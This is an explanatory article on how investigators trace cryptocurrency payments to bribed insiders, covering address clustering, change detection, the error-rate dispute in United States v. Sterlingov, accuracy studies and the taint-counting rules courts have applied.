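# Tracing cryptocurrency payments to bribed insiders

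## What a cryptocurrency payment records and what an investigator needs

Cryptocurrency tracing means finding out who paid whom in a digital currency, starting from the public record that most such currencies keep of their transactions. This record, called the blockchain, is a ledger copied across many computers, which add new transactions in batches, or blocks, without erasing old ones. It lists amounts, times and addresses. An address is a string of characters that can receive and send funds. It does not come with a name, so much of tracing involves identifying who controls each address.

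Investigators developed their methods largely on ransomware, thefts and drug markets, where they usually learn of the crime before they search for the money. But when someone bribes an insider, both parties want the payment, neither will report it, and there may be no victim until the insider acts. The payer may be a criminal group, a foreign state or, as a newer possibility, an AI-run wallet, where an AI agent decides on payments without a person approving each one.

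### One payment, step by step

In a hypothetical case, someone pays $5,000 to a worker who has access to a secure site. The payer uses a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a fixed value, here one dollar. The worker wants the money in a bank account.

The payer's tokens are held at an address controlled by a wallet, which consists of software and secret keys. The software computes a public key from each secret key. On Ethereum, it then derives the address by applying a cryptographic hash, a function that is infeasible to reverse, to the public key (Kavousi, Seres and Wang, 2026, *Proof of Source of Funds*). Anyone who has the secret key can sign a transfer out of the address. The network checks the signature, which does not identify the person who signed.

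The worker receives the tokens in their own wallet and sends them to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The worker sells the tokens there and withdraws dollars.

| Step | New record | Where it sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer sends 5,000 tokens to the worker | Both addresses, the token, the amount, the block and its time | Public ledger | Anyone |
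| Worker sends the tokens to the exchange | Worker's address, a deposit address, the amount, the time | Public ledger | Anyone |
| Exchange credits the worker's account | Which customer uses that deposit address; often the device and internet connection too | Exchange's internal systems | Exchange staff; police on request |
| Worker sells the tokens | Price, amount, new dollar balance | Exchange's internal ledger | Exchange staff; police on request |
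| Exchange pays out to the bank | Account holder, amount, date | Records of the exchange and the bank | Staff of both; police on request |

The worker's name first appears in the third row, and only because exchanges must identify their customers. The reason for the payment does not appear in any row. Ledger entries are permanent but "lack critical context", according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The first two rows show only 5,000 tokens passing from one address to a second and then a third. That could be a freelancer's fee, the price of a used car, or one person moving savings between two addresses. The messages between payer and worker, together with the worker's access, are what make it a bribe. An investigator therefore needs to identify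 the people behind the addresses and, separately, find some evidence of what the money was for.

### Coins, balances and tokens

If the payer had used bitcoin, the public ledger would list separate coins instead of balances. A coin can be any size, and it stays at an address until its owner spends it whole. Suppose $5,000 buys 0.05 bitcoin, and the payer's wallet controls two coins, of 0.03 and 0.04. The wallet uses up both and creates two new ones, 0.05 at the worker's address and 0.0199 in change at a new address the payer controls. The remaining 0.0001 is the network's fee. The ledger shows two coins going in and two coming out, but not which new coin is the payment or whether one person held both old coins. Analysts infer these things using rules that group addresses by probable owner.

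Every coin spent in a transaction refers to the earlier transaction that created it, so anyone can look up its history. This record is open but unwieldy. In *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy*, Emery and Latapy (2021) used free software to download the ledger up to March 2021, which held 623 million transactions and took up 360 gigabytes. The download took less than six hours, but extracting the data and indexing it for easy searching took about another week of computing.

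Ethereum works more like a bank's books. Each address has a balance, and a transfer lowers one balance and raises another. If the worker's address held 2,000 tokens before a bribe of 5,000, it holds 7,000 afterward. When 5,000 tokens leave the following week, nobody can tell from the ledger whether those were the bribe, so the analyst has to adopt a convention. Kavousi and colleagues treat both designs as one kind of graph, with addresses as points and transfers as arrows. Tracing then means searching for paths whose arrows run forward in time, because money cannot leave an address before it arrives.

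Stablecoins usually have an issuer, which Bitcoin does not. In the most common arrangement, this company takes in dollars and creates the same number of tokens, and a program on the blockchain records how many each address holds. FATF counted 259 stablecoins in circulation in mid-2025 and put their total value at $316 billion that October. Issuers can see every transfer of their token on the public ledger, and many can block an address or freeze its tokens, which gives investigators a rare chance to stop money while it is being moved. But issuers check the identity only of those who buy or redeem tokens directly with them, typically exchanges and institutions. In the invented case, the issuer could see the worker's address but would not have the worker's name.

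### Money inside an exchange

Many cryptocurrency owners never hold a key. Instead, a custodial exchange keeps their funds in its own wallets and runs an internal account for each customer. *Watch Your Back* (Gomez, Moreno-Sanchez and Caballero, 2022), a study of how malware operators move their bitcoin, calls this double ownership, since the exchange has the key to a deposit address while the customer decides where the money goes. An analyst who recognises such an address can identify the exchange but must still ask it who the customer is. Emery and Latapy observed that platforms also bundle many users' payments into single large transactions, which can make it hard to tell which customer sent a payment.

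If the payer and the worker had both been customers of the same exchange, the $5,000 transfer would most likely have been recorded only as two entries in the exchange's own books. Most transfers between customers of one exchange happen this way, FATF notes, and police and regulators have no direct access to those books. An outside analyst would not see the payment, but staff at a properly run exchange would find it the easiest kind to trace because they would have verified names for both the payer and the worker.

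### Forward, backward, and with no suspect

"Tracing" covers three tasks, which differ in what the investigator has at the outset.

Forward tracing starts at an address the investigator already has reason to examine and follows the money out of it. Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019), who studied how far such analysis can serve as evidence in court, describe a typical investigation as running from one or more suspect addresses to a known exit, usually an exchange. Ransom notes and scam emails supply starting addresses. Knowing where to stop is harder. An exchange mixes its customers' money, so an investigator who fails to recognise an exchange address and traces past it can pull in thousands or even millions of transactions by unconnected customers. Lists of named addresses help. Gomez and colleagues gathered 230,000 such addresses from open sources and expanded them to 116 million by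 grouping, but they caution that these lists cover only a small fraction of all Bitcoin addresses.

Backward tracing starts from the suspect and looks for the source of the funds. If the employer already distrusts a worker, police can obtain the exchange's records, find the worker's deposit, and trace it back through the worker's own address and the payer's to the service that supplied the payer. Gomez and colleagues measured what backward tracing adds in a study of 30 malware families. Four of the families used Bitcoin transactions to tell infected computers where to find their control servers. Fees consumed those coins, so a forward trace might never reach a sale at an exchange, but a backward trace could look for whoever had paid them in. Tracing in both directions found 13 such signalling addresses that earlier work had missed, including 8 that no forward trace could reach. In four of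 the 30 families, it also found new points at which police could ask for a name. However, a step backward may lead to a victim or a stranger, because anyone can send money to any address.

In scanning, the analyst looks at everyone's payments and tries to pick out the illicit ones, without a starting address or a suspect. This is by far the hardest of the three tasks, but it is the one that matters for an unknown bribe, because the other two require somebody to already suspect the payer or the worker.

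Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, tested a standard detector on 265,000 Bitcoin addresses labelled licit or illicit. On the usual test, which draws training and test addresses from the same periods, its F1 score was 0.85. F1 combines the share of illicit addresses caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. When Liang and colleagues trained the detector on addresses first seen up to March 2017 and tested it on later ones, the score fell to 0.29. It caught about 23 percent of the illicit addresses, and about 41 percent of its alarms were correct. The later set had 92,449 addresses, 4,889 of them illicit, so the detector found roughly 1,100 illicit addresses and raised roughly 1,600 false alarms. A simpler model caught half of the illicit addresses, but four in five of its alarms were false.

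This test was also easier than finding bribes, because one address in nineteen was illicit and bribes must be far rarer than that. If a day's 300,000 Bitcoin transactions, about the volume in 2021, included a single bribe, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 5,500 innocent payments and have less than one chance in four of flagging the bribe. This is only an illustration, because the detector rates addresses rather than payments, the data are nearly ten years old, and commercial firms have much more information. Better tools should reduce the false alarms, but they would help less with bribes that look like ordinary payments. Detectors learn from crimes that investigators have already labelled, such as ransomware and scams, and one $5,000 transfer between two unremarkable addresses looks like many honest ones.

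Letting a language model make the final decision does not obviously help investigators. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a research system in which AI agents gather evidence on Bitcoin transactions and a language model gives a verdict. The paper attributes about 94 percent of the credit for the system's flags to a fixed rule that reads a wallet's risk score. The system did not distinguish illicit from licit activity in new cases.

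Two cases in FATF's report suggest when scanning succeeds. An Indian exchange noticed a group of customers who connected from Southeast Asia, received the stablecoin USDT, sold it at once, withdrew rupees and did nothing else. Its staff could see this pattern repeated across many customers, along with shared devices and connections that no public ledger records. They eventually reached 21 of the customers, and the inquiry established that Indians working in scam centres were sending their wages home. In France, an exchange flagged a customer's small, frequent transfers to an outside wallet because that wallet had direct links to addresses already under sanctions for terrorist financing. The worker in the invented case receives, sells and withdraws like the Indian customers, but does so only once and is not part of a group.

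Exchanges can fail to notice money from a crime even when it is sent directly to them. Gomez and colleagues found 23 exchange-held addresses used by "clippers", malware that replaces an address the victim has copied with the thief's own. They were surprised that the exchanges had apparently not noticed.

### Before the harm and after it

A payment surfaces when someone able to act on it notices it. With a bribe, when this happens matters as much as whether it happens. Discovery means the payment surfaces before the harm, while the employer can still withdraw the worker's access. Reconstruction means investigators piece the payment together after the harm, to identify the payer, recover money or secure a conviction.

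A permanent ledger helps investigators reconstruct payments long after they were made. A transfer that nobody noticed in March is still on the ledger in November, when an arrest or a seized phone may give investigators one of its addresses to start from. Estimates by the analysis firm Chainalysis show how much can be recognised late. It first estimated that illicit addresses had received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), it raised that estimate to $46.1 billion because it had identified more such addresses. Its figure of at least $154 billion for 2025, in the *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026), will presumably grow in the same way. Even the revised estimates leave out payments that never came to notice.

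Reconstruction is also laborious. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate laundering, finds that analysts' time goes into assembling partial answers into an evidenced account of one incident, and that none of the earlier tools it reviews automates this step. A conviction two years after a payment shows that investigators could trace the money, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have identified the payment in the week it arrived.

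### Who does the work

Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs, the best-known analysis firms, sell tracing software and risk ratings to police forces and exchanges. Chainalysis markets Reactor for investigations, where there is usually a lead to follow, and KYT for monitoring transactions as they happen, usually without a lead. Each firm categorizes addresses differently, and FATF warns that this makes their results hard to compare.

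Police can demand records from exchanges and banks, but they generally need an open case first. Compliance staff at exchanges can review their customers' transactions without one, and FATF (2026), in its July update on the industry, recommended that exchanges use monitoring and analytics tools to detect suspicious patterns in them. However, these staff can monitor only their own customers, and a customer's file may list an occupation without showing what the person has access to at work. The employer knows this but can't see the payments.

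Independent investigators, from university groups to individuals who publish their findings online, use the public ledger and free tools such as GraphSense and BlockSci. They can follow the $5,000 as far as the exchange's deposit address, but they cannot compel the exchange to name its customer.

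## Grouping addresses and naming their owners

One person or company may use thousands of addresses, so analysts first try to sort addresses into clusters that each have a single owner. They then look for the owner's name, a step called attribution. If an analyst has correctly grouped 10,000 addresses into one cluster, identifying the owner of one address identifies the owner of them all. Any address that doesn't belong in the cluster will get the wrong name.

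### The common-input heuristic

When a Bitcoin wallet combines coins from several addresses in one payment, it must sign with the key to each address. Since people seldom share keys, analysts infer that all these addresses have the same owner, an inference known as the common-input heuristic. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, foresaw it in the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, which warned that such transactions "necessarily reveal that their inputs were owned by the same owner".

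The table continues the bitcoin version of the invented case. A and B are the payer's addresses that held 0.03 and 0.04 bitcoin, W is the worker's address, and C is the address that received the payer's change. The analyst does not know any of this at the start.

| Transaction | Spent from | Sent to | What the analyst infers | Clusters so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | W, C | A and B have one owner | {A, B} |
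| 2 | D, E | F, G | D and E have one owner | {A, B}, {D, E} |
| 3 | B, D | H | B and D have one owner, which joins the two clusters | {A, B, D, E} |
| 4 | C, E | J | C has the same owner as E | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| 5 | W | X | Nothing | Unchanged |

B, D and E each appear twice because the payer received more coins at addresses they had already used. Without this reuse, transaction 3 would not have joined the two clusters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) concluded that such a simple rule works so well mainly because of address reuse and avoidable merging of coins.

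The rule also leaves W out of every cluster because the worker spends it alone. Either F or G is probably the payer's change from transaction 2, but the rule doesn't show which until somebody spends one of them together with an address the analyst has already grouped.

### Finding the change

Transaction 4 shows that C belongs to the payer, so W must be the address that received the payment in transaction 1. If the payer had left C untouched for years, or spent it without combining it with funds from other addresses, the analyst would have had to guess.

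The amounts suggest that the 0.05 bitcoin sent to W was the payment and the 0.0199 sent to C was the change. If 0.0199 had been the payment, either of the payer's coins would have covered it, and the wallet would not have needed both. People also tend to pay round sums, such as 0.05. Wallet software can provide further clues because programs differ in technical settings, such as whether they set an earliest time for the network to accept a transaction. If only one of the two outputs is later spent with the same settings as transaction 1, that output is probably the change.

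Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, tested 26 rules of this kind on 35.26 million transactions whose change they could identify from later spending, such as transaction 4. Most of the rules made few errors, but each typically identified the change in only 10 to 30 percent of transactions. A machine-learning model that combined the clues found twice as many change outputs as a majority vote of the rules, at similarly low error rates. Owners who avoid reusing addresses are less likely to appear in this sample, so it is less clear how well the rules work on them.

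Wrongly predicted change can do a lot of damage because it joins two owners' entire clusters. Möser and Narayanan found that a few such errors could set off "cluster collapse", in which unrelated users end up in one enormous cluster. This happened even when they accepted only predictions above a strict threshold, and they had to add constraints on merging to prevent it. In a bribery case, an analyst who mistook W for the change in transaction 1 would put the payer and the worker in the same cluster, and that single error would make the bribe look like someone moving their own money.

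An analyst can better guess which outputs are change when a cluster has a long history. In *How to Peel a Million*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022) used the habits of the whole cluster, such as whether its change usually comes first or last in the list of outputs. Of the change outputs their method identified, 0.02 percent were wrong, compared with 12.7 percent for the next best method. But none of the clusters in their test belonged to an individual user.

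### When the grouping goes wrong

The common-input heuristic fails on coinjoins, transactions that several users build together to hide who paid whom, because each user signs for their own coins without giving anyone else a key. An analyst who applies it anyway merges the users' addresses and, as Fröwis and colleagues point out, all the clusters to which those addresses already belong. They warn that bad clustering can lead to missed convictions or even false ones.

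Analysis firms try to recognise coinjoins and leave them out, but this does not catch everything. After excluding the coinjoins they could detect, Möser and Narayanan still had to remove 370,000 transactions that belonged to a "supercluster" around Mt. Gox, an early exchange.

Shared custody causes a different error. An exchange can spend many customers' deposits in one transaction because it holds the keys. The heuristic then correctly groups the addresses under one controller, but that controller is the exchange. An investigator who mistook the cluster for one person's addresses would attribute thousands of strangers' payments to that person. Business partners or relatives who share a wallet can cause the same confusion on a small scale.

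*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to detect bad merges after they have been made. A neural network learns each address's place in the wider pattern of transactions. The method then arranges the addresses in a tree of smaller and larger groups, so that a merge between two dissimilar groups looks suspicious.

### Ethereum and other account-based ledgers

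Neither of these Bitcoin methods works on an ordinary Ethereum transfer, because it leaves from one address and produces no change. This includes the payment of 5,000 stablecoin tokens in the original version of the invented case. For such transfers, analysts rely more on recognising the deposit addresses of exchanges.

When tokens arrive at a customer's deposit address, the exchange typically moves them into a main wallet. An analyst who knows the main wallet can look for addresses that do little except forward what they receive to it. These are probably deposit addresses. Since each one usually serves a single customer, two outside addresses that send money to the same deposit address probably belong to the same person. If the worker had once topped up the exchange account from an older address, the analyst could connect that address to the one that received the bribe.

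This inference fails when someone else pays into the customer's account. If the payer had sent the tokens directly to the worker's deposit address, the rule would treat the payer's address as another of the worker's own. This is the same mistake as confusing payment and change on Bitcoin.

The analyst also has to find the exchange's main wallet. Merkle Science, an analysis firm, describes doing this by "dusting", which means sending tiny sums to an address and watching where they go next. This can reveal the wallets an exchange is actively using.

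### Putting a name to a cluster

Dusting is one kind of test payment. An investigator can also buy something from a drug market, or deposit a small sum with a mixer, and note which addresses the service uses. Confirming one address lets the investigator link its whole cluster to the service. Investigators also identify owners from seized servers, which may hold a service's own list of addresses, and from public posts in which people ask for donations or payment.

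The most detailed public account of how a firm does this comes from *United States v. Sterlingov*, the prosecution of a man accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. *Heuristic*, a guide on a Tampa criminal defence lawyer's website, reprints long passages of the court's opinion. Besides the common-input heuristic, Chainalysis uses leaked data, court documents, data partnerships and lists that exchanges share with it. It also studies how individual services build their transactions and writes clustering rules specific to each one. For example, one dark-web market paid network fees that rose with the size of the transaction, and Chainalysis used this pattern, along with many others, to identify the market's addresses. Such rules work best on large services, whose automated scripts produce regular patterns.

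A link to an exchange is usually the most useful to police, according to *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023), because they can ask the exchange for the customer's details. In Austria, the authorities can make some of these links without guessing because cryptocurrency service providers must report the addresses they control to the financial regulator. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) treats these reports as more trustworthy than any clustering rule, but notes that a provider can fail to disclose an address. The duty also covers only providers registered in Austria.

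### Early tests

Researchers can rarely check a cluster because they seldom know who owns the addresses. Jonas Nick's 2015 study was an early exception. He exploited a flaw in a lightweight Bitcoin wallet program to learn which addresses belonged to each of 37,585 user wallets. On average, the common-input heuristic could link about 69 percent of a wallet's addresses. That figure doesn't measure how often the heuristic wrongly included other people's addresses, and it reflects the wallet software and habits of more than ten years ago.

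For their 2022 paper, Kappos and colleagues obtained data from Chainalysis and built a test set of 120 clusters. Sixty were genuine clusters that Chainalysis had verified by hand, typically by asking the service concerned. The other 60 were false clusters that contained coinjoins. A machine-learning classifier told the two kinds apart with 89 percent accuracy. The test shows that false clusters look different from real ones, but it can't be used to estimate how common false clusters are in practice, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each.

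### The dispute over error rates in *United States v. Sterlingov*

Police arrested Roman Sterlingov in Los Angeles in April 2021. According to government figures cited by the journalists L33tz and Baydakova, the mixer Bitcoin Fog processed close to $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million related to drug markets and other dark-web sites. The prosecution's experts relied on Chainalysis's Reactor to show which addresses belonged to the mixer and which markets had dealt with it.

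The defence called Reactor "junk science" and asked the judge, Randolph Moss, to keep it out of the trial. Under US federal rules, a judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. One factor is the method's known or potential error rate, and Chainalysis had no figure for it. Moss held a series of hearings on the question in the summer of 2023.

Chainalysis's witness, Elizabeth Bisbee, testified that she did not know of a "single false positive" from its Reactor software. If anything, she said, the software left addresses out because the firm was cautious about adding them. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) describes a test that seemed to support her. The FBI had made undercover transactions with Bitcoin Fog and manually attributed five addresses to it. Reactor's Bitcoin Fog cluster included four of the five.

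Jonelle Still of the rival firm CipherTrace submitted a 41-page report for the defence. She called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete", and pointed out that no standards body oversees such firms (Fortune, 2024). But she agreed that the common-input heuristic was highly reliable. Her main technical objection was to the rules based on a service's behaviour, which she considered error-prone. Moss gave this objection little weight, partly because CipherTrace was developing its own version of such rules.

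The defence also wanted to inspect Reactor's source code, but the court refused. TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows* argues that the refusal severely limited Sterlingov's ability to contest the results. Chainalysis did give his lawyers details of the behavioural rules under a protective order. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Moss was concerned about letting Sterlingov himself see them because each disclosure could help people avoid detection.

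Moss admitted the evidence. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), dated February 29, he conceded that some of the methods had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not record an error rate in one central place. But he found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative". Experts on both sides had largely reproduced its results, and another firm's software had confirmed them. He noted that anyone with enough time could check particular clusters against the public ledger with pencil and paper, and he left the defence free to challenge the software before the jury.

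This evidence was better for identifying addresses Reactor had missed than ones it had wrongly included. The FBI knew that its five addresses belonged to the mixer, so it could count how many of them Reactor had found. It could not use them to learn how many of the other addresses in the cluster belonged to someone else. Bisbee would have known about a false positive only if somebody had discovered it and told her. A second firm's software is useful for catching careless work, but it may repeat the same false merges if it uses the same heuristic.

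A jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years. The federal appeals court in Washington heard his appeal in May 2026 and later upheld the conviction. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that the government had presented sufficiently reliable forensic evidence linking him to the mixer. Other US courts have admitted blockchain analysis too. Schwinger mentions one expert whom a New York court excluded because he lacked expertise himself. He could not name any specific tool he had used to review blockchain transactions.

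### Tests against the services' own records

The year after the ruling, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) published the kind of measurement missing from the hearings. *Ghost Clusters* compared Chainalysis's data with records from three seized services: the mixer BestMixer and the dark-web markets Hansa and Wall Street Market. The researchers first interviewed police investigators about how they use such data, then checked which addresses the two sets of records had in common, how well the flows of money matched, and what role each address played in the service.

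Chainalysis was between 24.54 and 94.85 percent accurate, and fewer than 0.5 percent of its results were false positives. This supports Bisbee's claim that the firm tends to leave addresses out. An investigator who sees no link to a known service therefore cannot conclude that there was none. Coverage changed over time and depended heavily on whether Chainalysis had identified certain key addresses. Lubbertsen and colleagues later added a second analysis firm to the comparison and found it difficult to generalise from the results.

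Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, reached a less favourable result for the common-input heuristic on its own. They used lists of addresses that European service providers had reported under a legal obligation. On those addresses alone, the heuristic never grouped addresses from different services together. Its recall was 0.71, meaning it put 71 percent of the pairs of addresses from the same service into the same cluster. But when they examined the full clusters, including addresses that no provider had reported, recall was 0.44 and precision, the share of what the heuristic groups together that really belongs together, was 0.36.

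Both sets of numbers can be true because they are calculated over different sets of addresses. If a service has reported 100 addresses, the heuristic might produce a cluster containing 60 of them and 90 others that nobody has reported. A test restricted to reported addresses leaves out the 90, so precision is 1.00. In a test of the full cluster, only 60 of the 150 addresses are known to belong to the service, so precision is 0.40.

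Counting pairs also favours large services. A service with 1,000 addresses has 499,500 possible pairs, while ten services with 100 addresses each have 49,500 in total. The large service has half of the addresses but 91 percent of the pairs, so a good result for it can hide poor results for all the others. Müller and colleagues found that one large service accounted for the high recall, and that the heuristic failed almost completely for some of the others.

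The low precision figure may be somewhat too pessimistic, because a test of this kind would count a correct grouping as an error if a provider forgot to report an address it controls. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that every address in a cluster belongs to the service the cluster is named after.

The result from Müller and colleagues is compatible with the low rate of false positives in *Ghost Clusters*, because the two studies tested different methods on different services. Lubbertsen and colleagues tested a commercial product, whose makers can reject doubtful merges and add information from outside the ledger, on three illicit services that police had already seized. Müller and colleagues tested the heuristic alone, on legal companies. So a court that hears about "clustering" needs to know whether an analyst ran the heuristic with free software or used a firm's checked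 data, and how well the method works for the particular service.

Chainalysis has presented the research on the three seized services as proof that its tools are "accurate and reliable". In *Hazy Transparency* (2026), an article that the exchange MEXC reposted from the news site Blockhead, critics object that Chainalysis already knew about these services and may have had access to data from them while developing its tools. Good results on familiar cases would not show how the software performs on a new one. The objection is reasonable, but its most extreme version, that Chainalysis simply copied the seized lists, is unlikely because copying would not have produced a score as low as 24.54 percent.

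The critics also tested the common-input heuristic themselves, using transactions from ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, which they converted into equivalent Bitcoin coinjoins. The heuristic wrongly included at least 7 percent of outside addresses and missed at least 18 percent of the mixer's own. In four of the ten pools, both rates were above 50 percent. The critics admit that the test was "particularly brutal", because the heuristic's assumptions do not hold for Tornado Cash at all. The test confirms what analysts already knew, that they should not apply the heuristic to coinjoins, but it does not measure how often a firm's software does so.

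More usefully, the critics point out that an investigator who encounters a new service may not know whether the heuristic works on that kind of service. They suggest that clustering might be good enough to justify further inquiries but not to convict someone. Müller and colleagues similarly ask prosecutors and judges to consider the heuristic's uneven reliability when they use it to support a suspicion, seize funds or prove a case.

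### What the tests mean for one worker's wallet

The recent tests all concern services, and most people who take a bribe do not run one. Nick's user wallets are a closer match, but even his average is a poor guide to the case of a worker who receives one payment and sends it to an exchange. The common-input heuristic works only when at least two addresses are spent together, and on Ethereum it would not apply to the worker's transfer at all. Behavioural rules need a transaction history, and a handful of transactions from a popular wallet program look like those of many other users.

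The investigator may not need to group the worker's addresses, because the ledger already shows the transfer from W to X. The analyst does have to recognise that X belongs to an exchange. Exchanges are large services, so the accuracy studies are relevant here, and their results suggest that success will depend heavily on which exchange it is. If the analyst's data include X, police will know which exchange to ask for a name; otherwise, X remains an unlabelled address.

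Clustering can also reveal more about the payer. In the earlier table, an analyst who examines W can see that the money came from A and B, which belong with C, D and E. If one of those five addresses had appeared in a ransom note, the payment to W would look suspicious, even though the worker's own behaviour had not changed. The analyst would find much less if the payer used new addresses with no such history.

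Even a low error rate can matter to someone who received a payment. If 0.5 percent of the addresses in a cluster of 100,000 were wrongly included, 500 addresses would be attributed to the wrong owner. These errors would hardly affect an estimate of how much money a drug market had handled, but someone who had received a legitimate payment from one of those addresses could appear to have been paid by the market. Before treating that person as a suspect, an investigator would need to check the links that put the payer's address in the cluster and look for evidence outside the ledger, such as an exchange's records or a key on a seized device.

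## Following sums from wallet to wallet and scoring the risk

Even an analyst who knows who controls every address has to decide how to count illicit money once it mixes with other money. Suppose a wallet holds two coins from a known theft and eight clean ones, and its owner pays three coins to someone else. Taint is the share of that payment the analyst counts as stolen, and it depends on the counting rule.

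### Counting rules

Suppose a wallet holds ten coins, two of them stolen, and three are paid out. Under the "poison" rule, any contact with illicit money taints the whole payment, so all three coins count as stolen. The "haircut" rule spreads the taint in proportion, so a fifth of the payment, or 0.6 coins, counts as stolen. "First in, first out" (FIFO) assumes that coins leave in the order they arrived, so the payment includes both stolen coins if they arrived first and neither if they arrived last.

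| Rule | Tainted coins in the payment of 3 | Tainted coins among the 7 left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Haircut | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| FIFO, stolen coins arrived first | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| FIFO, stolen coins arrived last | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under poison, two stolen coins become ten tainted ones, and the total keeps growing as people spend them. Haircut keeps the total at two but spreads a little taint to every later recipient. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) considers haircut less suitable for tracking because it marks so many transactions. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) prefers FIFO, which keeps the taint concentrated and lets an analyst trace a coin forward or back to its origin. But FIFO depends on knowing the order in which coins arrived, and *Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (2020) warns that this order may sometimes be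 wrong.

On Bitcoin, the analyst needs a counting rule only when a transaction combines coins. With stablecoins such as Tether's USDT, the analyst needs one at every address where the money mixes with other funds, because the program behind USDT only updates balances (Seymour, 2025, *Seizure and Return of Cryptocurrency*).

### What courts accept

The legal basis for FIFO is *Clayton's Case*, an English ruling from 1816 about who should recover money from a failed financial firm. The rule divides losses among innocent people and does not apply between a victim and the wrongdoer. Andrew Kull, a law professor at the University of Texas, has called it "just a convention". English courts can instead share out what remains in proportion to what each person is owed, which resembles haircut, on the argument that equally innocent people should bear the loss equally.

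In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, Farnhill (2024) held in the High Court in London that fraud victims may also use other methods, as long as the method is sound and properly evidenced and treats all innocent claimants alike. Fabrizio D'Aloia had lost about £2.5 million in stablecoins to a scam and was suing Bitkub, an exchange that he said had received some of the money. His expert claimed to have used FIFO but had not.

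One wallet in the case shows how much the rule matters. It held about 781,000 USDT when another 183,000 arrived, supposedly including some of D'Aloia's money. About 50,000 then left, 500,000 arrived from elsewhere, and the next morning 400,000 left. Under FIFO, none of the 400,000 came from the 183,000, because the opening balance covered both withdrawals. Haircut would attribute about 49,000 to the 183,000, while poison would taint the whole payment. D'Aloia's expert linked the 400,000 to his client's money by ignoring both the opening balance and the later deposit. Farnhill pointed out that the same method would have linked the payment to the sender of the 500,000 if the expert had been working for them. D'Aloia lost because he had not shown that any of his money reached Bitkub.

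The judge also accepted, on limited evidence, that Tether might be able to follow individual tokens through a mixture. Nobody in the case had tried this, and Seymour's account of the program gives some reason to doubt that Tether could do it.

American courts disagree about whether investigators may use such rules. In *Banco Cafetero* (1986), a federal appeals court let the government claim either that drug money was still in a bank account or that it had left with a withdrawal. The government needed only probable cause, and both claims could be plausible. In *Voigt* (1996), another appeals court rejected this kind of tracing where the government had to show that its claim was more likely true than not. Seymour finds *Voigt* more logical under that standard, because two incompatible claims cannot both be more likely true than not. Congress extended the stricter standard to civil forfeiture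 in 2000, but some courts still follow *Banco Cafetero*.

A rule close to the poison method applies under section 1957, a US money-laundering law that covers transactions of more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds. According to Spensley (2023), most federal appeals courts assume that a transaction of that size from a mixed account falls under the law. Spensley argues for a proportional rule instead, which courts have already used in some forfeiture cases.

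American investigators have also used "last in, first out" (LIFO), which assumes that the newest money leaves first. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2025) seeks about $225 million in USDT linked to investment scams. Agents used LIFO to trace money back from 22 accounts at the exchange OKX to 93 addresses where apparent victims had sent it. They reached 60 of the senders, and all but one said they had been scammed. This is good evidence that the trace led to scammers' addresses, but it cannot show that LIFO assigned the right tokens to each account.

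The roughly 434 suspected victims had sent about $19 million to those addresses, far less than the sum the government wants. But the complaint also relies on a law covering any property "involved in" money laundering. That property can include legitimate money used to disguise the rest, so the government depends less on an exact count of the victims' money.

LIFO met more resistance at the 2025 trial of Roman Storm, a co-founder of the mixer Tornado Cash. A tax agent used it to trace a scam victim's money through seven steps into the mixer. Under cross-examination, he conceded that FIFO could have led him to a different conclusion, according to DL News' *Roman Storm trial roiled by controversial testimony on stolen crypto link*. Independent investigators had found no sign that her money reached Tornado Cash.

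Analysis firms do not all use the same rule to trace funds. D'Aloia's solicitors wrote that they knew of no commercial software that strictly applied first in, first out (FIFO). Their expert said the firm Crystal taught its users to look for the largest next outgoing payment. Crystal's software also let him choose between the next payment in time and the one closest in amount. The sum he traced to Bitkub fell significantly between his two reports, and he said a key reason was his earlier use of TRM Labs' software. A traced sum is therefore hard to assess unless the analyst states the rule, the software and the choices they made.

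### Peel chains

Suppose a thief has a single coin worth 10 bitcoin and pays someone 0.05. Ignoring fees, the wallet spends the whole coin and sends 9.95 in change to a new address. The next payment of 0.05 leaves 9.90 at another new address, and after twenty payments 9 bitcoin remain. This pattern is called a peel chain, because each transaction peels a small sum off a large one. Large services routinely create long peel chains when they pay customers automatically, so the pattern is not suspicious in itself.

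Software has to recognise the change at every step to follow the chain. The program designed by Kappos and colleagues starts with the outputs where the sender's cluster usually puts its change. It checks whether each one has been spent, whether its address is of a type the cluster uses, and whether the next transaction has the cluster's usual technical settings. If exactly one output passes, the program moves on to the next transaction. If none or several pass, it stops.

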